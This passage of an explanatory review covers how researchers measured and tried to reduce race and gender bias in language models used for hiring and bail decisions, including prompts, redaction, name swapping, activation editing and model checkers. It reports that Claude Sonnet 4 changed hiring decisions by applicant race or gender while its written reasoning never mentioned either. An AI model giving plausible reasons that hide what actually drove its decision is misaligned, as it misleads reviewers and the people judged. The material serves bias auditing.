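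| Average | 2.0 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

Mistral Small's average gap rose from 2 points to more than 11. When instructed to check for hidden assumptions, it accepted 113 of 222 applications with Black names and 80 of the same applications with white names. Averaged over the four instructions, its acceptance rate for white applicants was about 75% of its rate for Black applicants, below the four-fifths (80%) threshold used in American employment law. The models also favoured women, usually by less.

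No instruction was best for every model. The legal reminder left GPT-4o with a gap of about 1 point and Claude Sonnet 4 with a gap of 11. The instruction from Tamkin and colleagues worked best for Mistral Small, but it was the second worst for Gemini. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each number comes from fewer than 500 decisions. Even so, an employer couldn't pick an instruction that worked well on one model and expect it to work on another.

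Karvonen and Marks removed one obvious possible cause of the gaps, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, and found gaps of similar size. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Their data point to a lower acceptance rate as another likely cause. With short prompts, Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants, but with the Meta details it accepted only 40%. A slight preference for one group can change the outcome for borderline applicants, and a stricter model has more of them than a model that accepts nearly everyone. Two of Google's open models fit this explanation. With the Meta details, Gemma-2 27B still accepted about 80% of applicants and had an average gap of 2 points, while Gemma-3 12B accepted 54% and had a gap of 10.

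The short prompts may therefore have hidden a preference that the instructions never removed. Acceptance rates don't explain everything, since Mistral Small accepted about a third of applicants under the instruction from Tamkin and colleagues and still had a gap of only 4 points. But testers should make a tool as strict as it will be in use. A bail tool that recommends release for nearly everyone in a test could look fair and then treat groups differently when a court tightens its policy.

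Karvonen and Marks report no results without an anti-bias instruction, so their experiment can't show whether the instructions shrank a much larger gap or did nothing. Their prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and all the résumés were for IT jobs.

### Results on other models

The models in that experiment are older than most of those in the 2026 audits, and newer ones may do better. Gao and colleagues found no detectable race gap in GPT-5.4-mini, but that doesn't show how the model would behave if an employer described its culture and asked for only the top 10% of applicants.

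*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with a newer model. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared with 12 male and 12 female names, and the models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Women's names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points. When the researchers told the models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name, the gap was still 0.14 points.

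The instruction that Hoffstedde and colleagues tested clearly didn't come close to removing the bias, but it may have helped a little in some models. Their conclusion that it failed in all five is slightly stronger than their results support. The change was not statistically significant, but the margin of error includes a reduction of up to about 40% in the gap. In standardised units, the bias fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o and from 0.31 to 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while it rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tested only one wording.

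Earlier models gave similar results. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) added a line to hiring prompts telling models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion and that they must evaluate candidates fairly. This didn't consistently reduce the differences in how the models treated men and women. With one of the prompts meant to reduce bias, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé.

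That study's measure of bias is weak, however. Gerszberg and colleagues define bias as one minus a p-value, which indicates how confident a researcher can be that a difference exists but not how large it is. With enough data, tiny and huge gaps both score close to 1, so an instruction could halve a gap without improving the score. The wording of their instructions may also have been ambiguous, since a statement about valuing diversity could be interpreted as a request to favour women.

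### How a bias can shrink and keep its pattern

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2025) examines how much of a model's original bias remains when someone gives it a task. The researchers used 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, the pronoun could refer to either person, as in this made-up example: "The carpenter phoned the nurse because he was late." In the other half, only one reading makes sense.

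For each occupation, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose it with a male pronoun than with a female one. A positive number means the model links the job with men, and a negative number with women. They measured this once from the model's most probable continuations and again by asking it a multiple-choice question. To get the average bias, they ignored the signs and averaged the numbers over 40 occupations.

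For Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 21.96% to 9.88% when the researchers asked a question. Yet the correlation between occupations' biases before and after the question was at least 0.94 for every model they tested. Correlation can stay high while the average falls because it measures whether the pattern across occupations stays the same, whatever the size of the biases. The invented example below multiplies every bias by 0.45, roughly the ratio of Llama 3 70B's average after the question to its average before.

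| Occupation | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | +40 | +18 |
| Cashier | −10 | −4.5 |
| Nurse | −50 | −22.5 |
| Average size | 33.3 | 15.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, even though average bias fell by more than half. It would still be 1 if every number in the second column were a hundredth of the corresponding number in the first. A high correlation therefore can't show that prompting failed to reduce bias. It does mean that the remaining bias is probably in the same places, which can help an auditor decide what to test first.

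In this experiment, asking an ordinary question reduced the bias, without any anti-bias instruction. Sivakumar and colleagues then tried to reduce it further. The table shows some of their results for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Average bias | Correct answers | Correlation with original bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8% | 94.9% | 0.98 |
| Anti-bias instruction | 25.8% | 94.2% | 0.96 |
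| Self-correction through explanation | 29.0% | 94.0% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 90.3% | 0.69 |
| Statement that most people in a job are of the less expected sex | 9.3% | 96.0% | −0.47 |

A plain instruction did little to reduce bias, and asking the model to correct itself made the bias slightly worse. Replacing the original words with neutral placeholders before asking again worked much better but reduced accuracy somewhat. Another method told the model, for example, that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, and many of the biases changed direction. A court could hardly use this method, however well it worked, because it puts false statements about groups of people into the prompts.

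Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no method works consistently, partly because the correlation stayed above 0.9 when they tried the placeholders on two other models. As explained above, correlation is a poor test of success. A court would need to know how large the remaining bias is, and whether it affects decisions about people as well as guesses about pronouns.

One result from the pronoun test does fit the hiring experiments. When Llama 3 8B was asked a question without examples, its average bias was 49% on the ambiguous sentences and 7% on the clear ones. The bias was larger when the text didn't determine the answer, just as a preference in hiring matters most for borderline applicants.

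### Removing names and other cues

With redaction, a clerk or program deletes or masks a detail before the model reads the file, instead of instructing the model to ignore it. Two files that differ only in that detail become identical.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested this with an OpenAI program that replaces names with a placeholder. It found every name in the Japanese résumés, and the advantage for women fell from 0.139 points to almost nothing. This drop was inevitable because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. The result confirms that the program works, but not that removing names is enough in real applications, which contain other clues to gender.

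Two side effects are more informative. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder conflicted with its safety filter. The other four models gave different scores to identical redacted texts about 17% of the time, even with randomness set to zero.

Karvonen and Marks tested a clue to race that remains after names are deleted. They added one line to résumés without names, saying that the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same cities. All four open models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. Most of the bias seen with names remained, with an average gap of about 8 points for Mistral Small, compared with 12 when names were used, and about 8 for Gemma-3 12B, compared with 10.

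A college can also suggest prestige or a particular kind of education, so race may not fully explain the college gap. Karvonen and Marks addressed this objection by editing the models' internal signals for race, which greatly reduced that gap too.

Deleting more lines helps, but it is hard to know how many to delete. Tan and colleagues studied résumés for jobs in Singapore and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender from a résumé without a name. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The model scored about 0.97 on ethnicity when the only personal detail was the languages a candidate spoke, and 0.13 when there were no personal details. Gender was harder to guess from a single clue. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with volunteering and hobbies as well. Human volunteers who read all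 these details also guessed almost perfectly, so redacting only names wouldn't hide ethnicity and gender from a human reviewer either.

An employer can delete hobbies from a CV without losing much, but the languages an applicant speaks may matter for the job. Court files are harder to redact. A shoplifter's address may suggest his race, but it shows that he has a stable home, which is a reason to release him. A clerk could replace the address with a note that he has lived in the same place for three years. Nothing similar works for his criminal record, which may correlate with race but is central to the decision. The way he speaks in the police interview is also hard to hide, because rewriting his words could change their meaning.

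Redaction may work better for short texts that contain few clues. Huijzer and Chen had their two models summarise the scenarios, masked the words that revealed the person's group, and asked for a decision based on the summary. They found little evidence of bias, apart from some differences by age for GPT-3.5 in English. This suggests the models didn't choose very different facts for different groups in their summaries. But leaving out one important fact is much easier when summarising a 50-page transcript than a 120-word scenario.

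### Swapping names and averaging the answers

A user who doesn't want to delete a name can run the same file under several names and average the results. Suppose a model scores a defendant's risk of missing court from 0 to 100, the court treats anything above 50 as high, and two defendants have identical files except for their names.

| | Score under name A | Score under name B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
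| Defendant with name A | 54 | 48 | 51 |
| Defendant with name B | 54 | 48 | 51 |

Without the correction, the first defendant gets 54 and counts as high risk, while the second gets 48 and does not. With it, both get 51. If f(x, a) is the score for file x under name a, the corrected score is

½ × [f(x, a) + f(x, b)]

The defendant's real name doesn't affect this number, so the name can't cause unequal treatment, and no one needs to know why the model reacts to it. The calculation also avoids the placeholder that GPT-4o often refused to process.

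But the average isn't necessarily the right score. In the example, the second defendant has gone from low to high risk, and the calculation doesn't show whether 48, 51 or 54 is closest to the truth. If the model exaggerates the risk of everyone with an earlier arrest, it will do so for every version of the file, and averaging won't correct the error. Averaging also doesn't remove proxies. If the file mentions Howard University, that detail will appear under both names and can still affect the score.

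Changing the name in a long file is also harder than it looks, because pronouns, relatives' names and quotations may have to change too. The result can be implausible, such as a woman who attended Morehouse, a men's college. Each extra characteristic multiplies the number of versions. Testing two races and two sexes requires four runs, and adding three age groups raises that to twelve.

The same method can cancel the effect of order. Suppose a model compares two parents in a custody dispute. It gives the mother 7 and the father 6 when her statement comes first, and the reverse when his comes first. Both average 6.5, so the apparent preference came entirely from the order. Tan and colleagues compared each pair of résumés in both orders and averaged the results, but the differences between ethnic groups remained. Swapping removed the advantage of being listed first, but the résumés still included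 languages and hobbies.

For yes-or-no decisions, averaging often produces no answer. If a model recommends release under one name and detention under the other, the result is a tie. The sensible response is probably to withhold the recommendation and tell the judge why. The disagreement is useful information because it shows that the model's advice either depended on something irrelevant or was unstable. Running each version several times would help distinguish the two.

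### Asking for reasons

If a model has to explain its decision, it might rely more on relevant facts, and a reviewer might notice when it doesn't. Karvonen and Marks tested both ideas by asking models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering yes or no. In a further test, they added a rule to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. The table shows the gap in favour of Black applicants, averaged over the four instructions and rounded to whole points, and the share of all applicants accepted.

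| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash: gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accepted | GPT-4o: gap | GPT-4o: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, answer only | 0 | 80% | 1 | 75% |
| Meta details, answer only | 8 | 49% | 7 | 59% |
| Meta details, reasons first | 0 | 87% | 4 | 80% |
| Meta details, reasons first, top-10% rule | 7 | 47% | 5 | 20% |

Karvonen and Marks say the bias disappeared when the models gave reasons and returned with the top-10% rule. That fits Gemini's results well, but GPT-4o still had a gap of about 4 points when it gave reasons.

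Reasoning doesn't seem to have made Gemini fairer. When it had to give reasons, it accepted 87% of applicants instead of 49%, so it had far fewer borderline cases. When the top-10% rule brought the rate back down to 47%, the gap was almost as large as it had been without reasons. An employer who tested only the third prompt in the table might conclude that reasoning had solved the problem, when it had mostly made the tool more lenient.

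A gap of a few percentage points can also be a large relative difference. Under the top-10% rule and the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 28 of 222 applications with Black names and 14 of 222 with white names. The gap is about 6 percentage points, but applications with Black names were twice as likely to lead to an interview.

Other studies also found that asking for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias. Tan and colleagues asked 18 models for a short explanation before each decision. The average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in head-to-head comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant overall trend. In tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, asking for reasons cut hiring rates by 15% to 40%, the opposite of its effect on Gemini. Requiring an explanation can therefore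 change how strict a tool is. A court that adds this requirement should check how many people the tool now recommends detaining.

### What the reasons leave out

Written reasons can fail to reveal bias to the person reading them, which weakens the case for having them. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning of models that had shown significant bias, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o read it.

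The researchers then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In a selective hiring test, it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the researchers changed the applicant's race or gender, but the model never mentioned either in its reasoning.

One pair of answers shows why a reviewer would struggle to detect bias from written reasons. The résumé described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military, and an engineering degree. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model wrote that military skills would transfer to a technology company and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, it wrote that his lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier, and rejected him. The model mentioned the military background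 and the unpolished résumé in both answers, but treated them as minor for Williams and decisive for Baker.

Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. A reviewer who read only the rejection could check every fact in it and find nothing wrong, because the bias was in how much weight each fact received. Similarly, in bail hearings, a model might describe a missed court date as minor for one defendant and serious for another, and each explanation would seem sensible to the judge who read it.

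Some of the 63 changes may have been due to ordinary instability, but that can't easily explain a consistent 10-point advantage for one group. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more revealing in tasks that a model can solve only by working through the steps. When screening a résumé, by contrast, the model can reach a decision without written reasoning and then produce a plausible explanation.

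Written reasons can still reveal a factual mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, or a consideration the law forbids. If a model mentioned race in its reasons, that would be a clear warning. But leaving race out is no evidence that it didn't matter, so a lawyer appealing a decision can't rely on the stated reasons to reveal bias. Running the file again with a different name would be a better test.

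### A second model as a checker

Having one model check another could be an inexpensive alternative to human review. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models*, using Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, as the first judge. A second model read the question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then gave the final answer. The researchers didn't tell the second model to look for bias.

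The biases in this study were errors of judgment, not racial or gender bias. The researchers added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions with known answers. The cue was either a claim that most people preferred a certain option, a claim that leading experts preferred it, irrelevant information, or the user's own opinion. The table shows the share of correct answers across all four kinds of cue.

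| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o always checks | 82.4% |
| A checker chosen for each kind of cue | 88.4% |

The best single checker added only about 2 percentage points. The larger gain of almost 8 points required knowing in advance which kind of cue each question contained. A court usually wouldn't know, for example, that a case file contains a cue that will push the model to defer to an expert.

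A badly chosen checker can also make the results worse. GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the four cues, but when the user stated an opinion, accuracy fell from 65.5% without a checker to 64.0% with GPT-4o. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of questions correctly on its own when the prompt claimed majority support for one option. As a checker on the same kind of question, it was right only 40% of the time. A court therefore can't choose a checker just by how well a model performs alone.

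These results don't show whether a second model could catch racial bias. Karvonen and Marks's experiment suggests that reading the first model's reasons wouldn't be enough. GPT-4o checked the reasons for mentions of race or gender and found none, because they contained none. Asking a second model to decide the case independently would be more useful, but two models can agree because they share a bias, such as the slight preference for Black names in most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested. A better use of a second run is to change the name or the order and compare the answers, which doesn't require a second model.

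## Editing the model's internal signals while it runs

A language model can infer a person's race from their college or way of speaking, even after their name is deleted. An engineer with access to the model's internal signals, called activations, can try to cancel that inference, whatever clue it came from. When Karvonen and Marks did this in four open models, race gaps of up to about 11 percentage points in hiring tests shrank to less than 2.5. Other methods have done less well, and some edited models looked fair only because they rejected everyone or stopped answering. Auditors can also use these signals to find bias that they would miss by changing names. But courts that rent a commercial model don't normally have this access, and none of these studies tested a correction on court files.

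### Race as a direction

At each layer, a model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,048 numbers. The list marks a point in space, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. If the points for texts about Black applicants tend to fall to one side of the points for texts about white applicants, the line between the two groups' average points gives a direction for race. A text's position along that line shows how strongly the model associates the person with one group or the other.

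These directions form on their own during training, probably because knowing who a text is about helps a model predict the next word. An instruction to ignore race leaves the race signal in place. But each layer works with what earlier layers pass on, so if an engineer gives every file the same position along the race direction, later layers can't use that position to tell the files apart.

### Affine concept editing, step by step

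Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which has five steps:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by that activation's standard deviation. This keeps activations that vary widely for other reasons from dominating.
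3. Rescale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction, u.
4. Find the position of each group's average along u, and take the midpoint, b.
5. While the model is in use, replace each list of activations v with v − (v·u − b)u, at every layer and for every token.

The projection, v·u, is the position of v along the direction. Multiplying the matching numbers in v and u and adding the results gives its value.

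Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and both vary equally, so step 2 doesn't change the direction. The two groups' averages are (3, 1.5) and (1.8, −0.1). Their difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages' projections onto u are 3 and 1, so b = 2.

A new file produces v = (5, 0). Its projection is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, the same as the first group's average. This is 1 above the midpoint of 2, so the edit subtracts 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (4.4, −0.8). The new projection is 4.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 2. A file with a projection of 1 would move the other way and also end at 2. The edit changes v only along u, so differences between files at right angles to u remain.

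A simpler method sets the projection to zero instead of the midpoint. In the example, this would turn (5, 0) into (3.2, −2.4). But the groups average 3 and 1, so zero is not a neutral value. The edit would move every file to a position that rarely occurred in training, and the later layers might not process it properly.

In early tests by Karvonen and Marks, zeroing worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest this may be because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large. That would fit the example, since larger values can put the midpoint further from zero, but they didn't test the explanation directly.

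### Results in four open models

Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from the short scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, then applied them to real résumés in long prompts with company details. This is a good test of whether the directions work only on one kind of text. Race and gender gaps usually fell below 1 point, and fell below 2.5 points in every setting, including one with details about General Motors and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every prompt also contained an anti-bias instruction, so the results show the combined effect of editing and instructions.

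The edit also greatly reduced the gap between applicants from historically Black and mostly white colleges, although the researchers had used names, not colleges, to find the race direction. The edit's main advantage over redaction is that nobody has to list every clue to race in the file.

The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts.

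| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Loss (points) | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The knowledge losses are small, except perhaps for Gemma-3 12B. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model judges a résumé or a bail file, so a court would need to test accuracy on its own task.

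The acceptance rates are more concerning. Karvonen and Marks say the rates changed mainly because the edit corrected bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Its race gap was about 10 points, so raising white applicants to the rate for Black applicants would increase the overall rate by only 5 points. Closing a smaller gender gap in the same way would add less than 5 more. The overall rate actually rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made the model more lenient, which can shrink the gap by itself.

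The result for Mistral Small is the most convincing of the four because the model became stricter and its gap still almost disappeared, so leniency can't explain the change. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

### An earlier method that transferred poorly

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) got weaker results from two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented profiles of university and job applicants, each with a name that suggested one of four races, and asked the models for a yes-or-no decision on each applicant.

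The researchers looked for a "race subspace" in Gemma, a set of 500 directions rather than a single one. They trained it so that replacing the part of one applicant's activations inside the subspace with the same part of another's would change the decision as if the names had changed. The swap gave the expected decision about 85% of the time. To correct bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races, at one layer and only for the last token.

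The bias score measures how much decisions vary by race for the same qualifications. It is 0 if every race gets the same answer and 50 if the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two. The table shows Gemma's results.

| Test | Bias score before | Bias score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55% | 60% |
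| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 64% | 67% |
| Hiring, with the admissions subspace | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

In the first two rows, averaging reduced bias by 57% and 38%. Instructions did worse than averaging, and telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. For LLaMA, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions but didn't work in hiring.

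The fourth row shows why the bias score isn't enough. After the seemingly trivial change of turning the profile into a bulleted list, Gemma rejected 96% of applicants with the same correction, and the bias score fell because it accepted so few. In the last row, replacing all the activations at that layer with an average worked almost as well as averaging only the race subspace, so the improvement may have had little to do with race.

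Nguyen and Tan count the transfer from admissions to hiring as a success, but removing 500 random directions also worked surprisingly well there, lowering the bias score to 4.0, compared with 2.7 for removing the race subspace. In the two main tests (the first two rows of the table), removing random directions made Gemma reject everyone, as did removing the race subspace in the hiring test. Zeroing caused the same kind of damage in Gemma-3.

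Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks did better. Their models were 6 to 13 times the size of Gemma 2B. They edited one direction per attribute instead of 500, and did so at every layer and token. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it is too early to credit the midpoint formula alone.

### Changing individual neurons

Other methods change single activations, usually called neurons, instead of a direction across many of them. Lin and colleagues hold the most biased neurons at a constant value. To find these neurons, they raise each one's activation from zero to its actual level and add up how much this skews the prediction. They use one version of this method to look for neurons that push the model to predict a person's group from a stereotyped word, and the other to look for neurons that make the model describe groups differently.

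The second version cut Llama 3.1 8B's gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers from 25 points to 1 on a test of whether a model assumes, for example, that a developer is a man. It was less successful on StereoSet, where the model chooses between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to complete a sentence. The model chose the gender stereotype 77% of the time before the correction and 70% after, while an unbiased model would choose it half the time.

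Permanently changing a neuron to reduce bias may also disrupt something useful that it does. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) therefore describes a method that weakens selected neurons by an amount that changes during a conversation. Another language model scores the replies for bias, and the program combines this score with an estimate of how much bias has carried over from earlier turns.

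In tests on Mistral 7B, Nadeem and colleagues' method reduced bias in all six categories of a question-answering benchmark. It came first in only three of them, although they present it as consistently the best. For race, it lowered the bias score from 45.9 to 28.7, while an existing method that adds directions to the activations lowered it to 19.8.

The published formula multiplies the selected neurons by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the bias score, so it weakens them least when the bias is greatest. This is probably a misprint, such as a missing minus sign, but a court's contractor couldn't safely copy the method without first confirming the correct formula.

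It is also unclear whether the neurons that respond to a stated race or sex are the same ones that respond to indirect clues. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which locates neurons by comparing prompts that name different groups, does not answer this question. Affine concept editing has an advantage here because Karvonen and Marks tested it on the college cue.

### When a model looks fairer because it stops answering

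Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found a flaw in how researchers often measure success. They studied BBQ, a benchmark with two kinds of question. Ambiguous questions leave out the information needed to answer them, such as which of two people struggled with a phone, so the correct answer is "unknown". Clear questions include that information.

For ambiguous questions, the bias score is the share of questions the model answers with a person, multiplied by how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype:

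score = share answered × (2 × share of answers that match the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model names someone in 90% of ambiguous questions, and 70% of those answers match the stereotype while 30% go against it. Its bias score is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. If an edit makes it name someone only 45% of the time, and 70% of those answers still match the stereotype, the score halves to 0.18 even though the model is just as biased when it does name someone.

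Removing a bias direction from Qwen2.5-7B reduced its lean towards stereotypes on ambiguous questions in all 11 categories of the BBQ benchmark, but on clear questions in only 8. In a check of 1,500 clear questions, 20.8% of the answers switched incorrectly to "unknown". In one comparison on questions about age, a one-line instruction reduced the lean, while removing the direction slightly increased it.

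However, at the strength Li and colleagues used in their main test, the edit reversed the signal along the direction and made it seven times as large, instead of moving it to a midpoint. The effect also depended on the model. Llama 3.2 3B became less biased on clear questions in all six categories tested, and its answer rate hardly changed. In Qwen, a direction calculated from how each answer option responds to small changes in the activations worked better and changed the answer rate one-fourteenth as much.

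The same trade-off seems milder in Lin and colleagues' results on BBQ. For Llama 3.1 8B, their second version raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 74.5% and lowered it on clear ones from 91.2% to 89.0%. Prompting the model to correct itself raised accuracy on ambiguous questions to 87.7%, but accuracy on clear ones fell to 73.0%. In court, a tool that answers "unknown" when the file contains the answer is less useful, and possibly unfair if it does so more often for one group.

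### Using internal signals to audit a model

An auditor can also use a concept direction to measure bias without correcting it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes a test that removes explicit mentions of the group from a file, moves the activations to a neutral position along the gender or race direction, and then pushes them in small steps towards each end. If the model's decision changes steadily as the activations move, it depends on that signal. The slope of a line fitted to the results gives an estimate of how strong the dependence is.

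The next table compares this internal test with two ordinary input tests, using 1,000 German credit profiles. It shows how much more likely a model was to predict bad credit for women than for men, in percentage points, so negative numbers mean the model favoured women. The internal test measures the change per step from neutral to one end of the direction.

| Model | Sex stated in the profile | Names given almost only to one sex | Internal test |
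|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B (finance model) | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

An auditor who changed only the stated sex would have found Llama 3.1 almost neutral. Strongly gendered names revealed a larger bias, close to what the internal test had indicated. This is good evidence that the internal test can detect a bias that affects real outputs. The internal test also didn't produce false positives everywhere, since both kinds of test showed differences of less than 1 point for most models in university admissions and medical questions.

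The results for criminal trials are harder to interpret. Cyberey and colleagues adapted hypothetical trials from Hofmann and colleagues. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, switching the defendant's statement from standard to African American English raised the conviction rate by about 3 points. In the internal test, the increase was 20 points. But with the defendant's race stated explicitly in the prompt, the conviction rate was 15 points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants.

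Saul-7B is clearly sensitive to race or something closely related to it, but it's uncertain how this would affect an actual defendant. The researchers found their race direction by comparing sentences in the two dialects, so it may partly represent dialect or informality. A second direction, based on texts in which people wrote as members of different races, had an effect in the same direction, but of only 4.6 points. An internal test can also push the signal further than any real file would. The test is most useful as a warning of where to look for bias, and auditors can then search for names or phrases that produce the same effect.

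A model's internal signals can also be biased in ways its answers don't reveal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for expertise in these signals by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences a beginner might write. They then asked work-related questions as users of different backgrounds. In Gemma-2 2B, white and Black users scored higher on this direction than Hispanic and Asian users, though the reading level of the answers hardly varied by race.

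This internal estimate can affect decisions. When Fuentes and Mueller artificially lowered it in a hiring test, the share of applicants Gemma-2 9B accepted fell from 78% to 53%. But they lowered the estimate by much more than it differs between groups, so the result doesn't show that those differences change who gets hired.

### Limits of editing

Editing requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks couldn't use it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. A court could run an open model on its own computers or ask a supplier to make the edit, but it would have to repeat the calculation and the tests whenever the model changed. Nguyen and Tan warn that the technique could also make a model favour a group deliberately. A defence lawyer couldn't detect such an edit by reading the prompt, so the court would have to disclose any edits and let an outside expert inspect them.

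Someone also has to name each attribute in advance and collect example texts for it, so the method wouldn't remove a bias that nobody had thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks tested only for bias between Black and white applicants and between men and women. Their results don't show whether the method would work for disability, age, or a combination such as older Asian women.

Some information about race may remain after the edit. Suppose a model has two activations, which are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for people in group A and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for people in group B, with both pairs equally common within each group. Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives no direction to edit. But the product of the two activations still reveals the group, since it is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*,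 note that methods based on straight-line directions protect only against classifiers that use weighted sums. A more flexible classifier can often recover the attribute, and so might the later layers of a language model, which are also flexible.

Simai and colleagues propose a stronger method that trains a second network to rebuild the activations from a version with no information about the attribute. They prove that it removes all trace of the attribute and keeps everything else, but only if the training succeeds perfectly and the other information is statistically independent of the attribute. Criminal records in American data are not independent of race, so a court that wanted to remove every trace of race would have to discard part of the criminal record, the same problem it faces with redaction.

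Removing an attribute can also do harm when the task requires that attribute. *GGSS* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, found that an edit strong enough to minimise bias made a model much worse at reporting the attribute in close-up photographs of faces. A weaker edit kept more of this ability and still removed much of the bias. A hospital might need the weaker edit, or none, for a condition that affects men and women differently.

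Even a perfect edit would ensure only equal treatment, and the model's errors could still differ between groups. Removing sex from a language model's internal signals could make it overstate women's risk of reoffending, as COMPAS did in Broward County. Moving the model's representation of every defendant to the midpoint of the race direction would not change their arrest records, and differences in those records can be enough to make false positive rates unequal between racial groups.

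## Whether people notice and resist biased recommendations

Courts and employers often rely on a person to catch any bias left in a tool's advice, but in experiments people mostly didn't catch it. Volunteers who picked job candidates without AI treated racial groups about equally, but when a simulated AI recommended only members of one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. This is partly because one reviewer sees too few cases to notice a moderate bias. However, some professionals have narrowed the gap between groups in a tool's advice. Most of the experiments also used members of the public, so they are only a rough guide to what a judge would do.

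### What a reviewer would have to notice

A judge who wants to correct a biased bail tool needs her own view of the defendant's risk to compare with the score. She also has to know that the tool tends to be too harsh on some group, which she can rarely learn from a single file. Then she has to override only the scores that are wrong, because lowering every score by the same amount would not change the difference between the groups.

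Automation bias can keep people from noticing or resisting biased recommendations. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, describe two forms of it. People fail to notice that a tool has made a mistake, or they follow its advice without considering information that contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts this with algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing that it can be wrong. A judge who ignores the tool keeps its bias out of her decisions, but she also loses its information, and her decisions still reflect any biases of her own.

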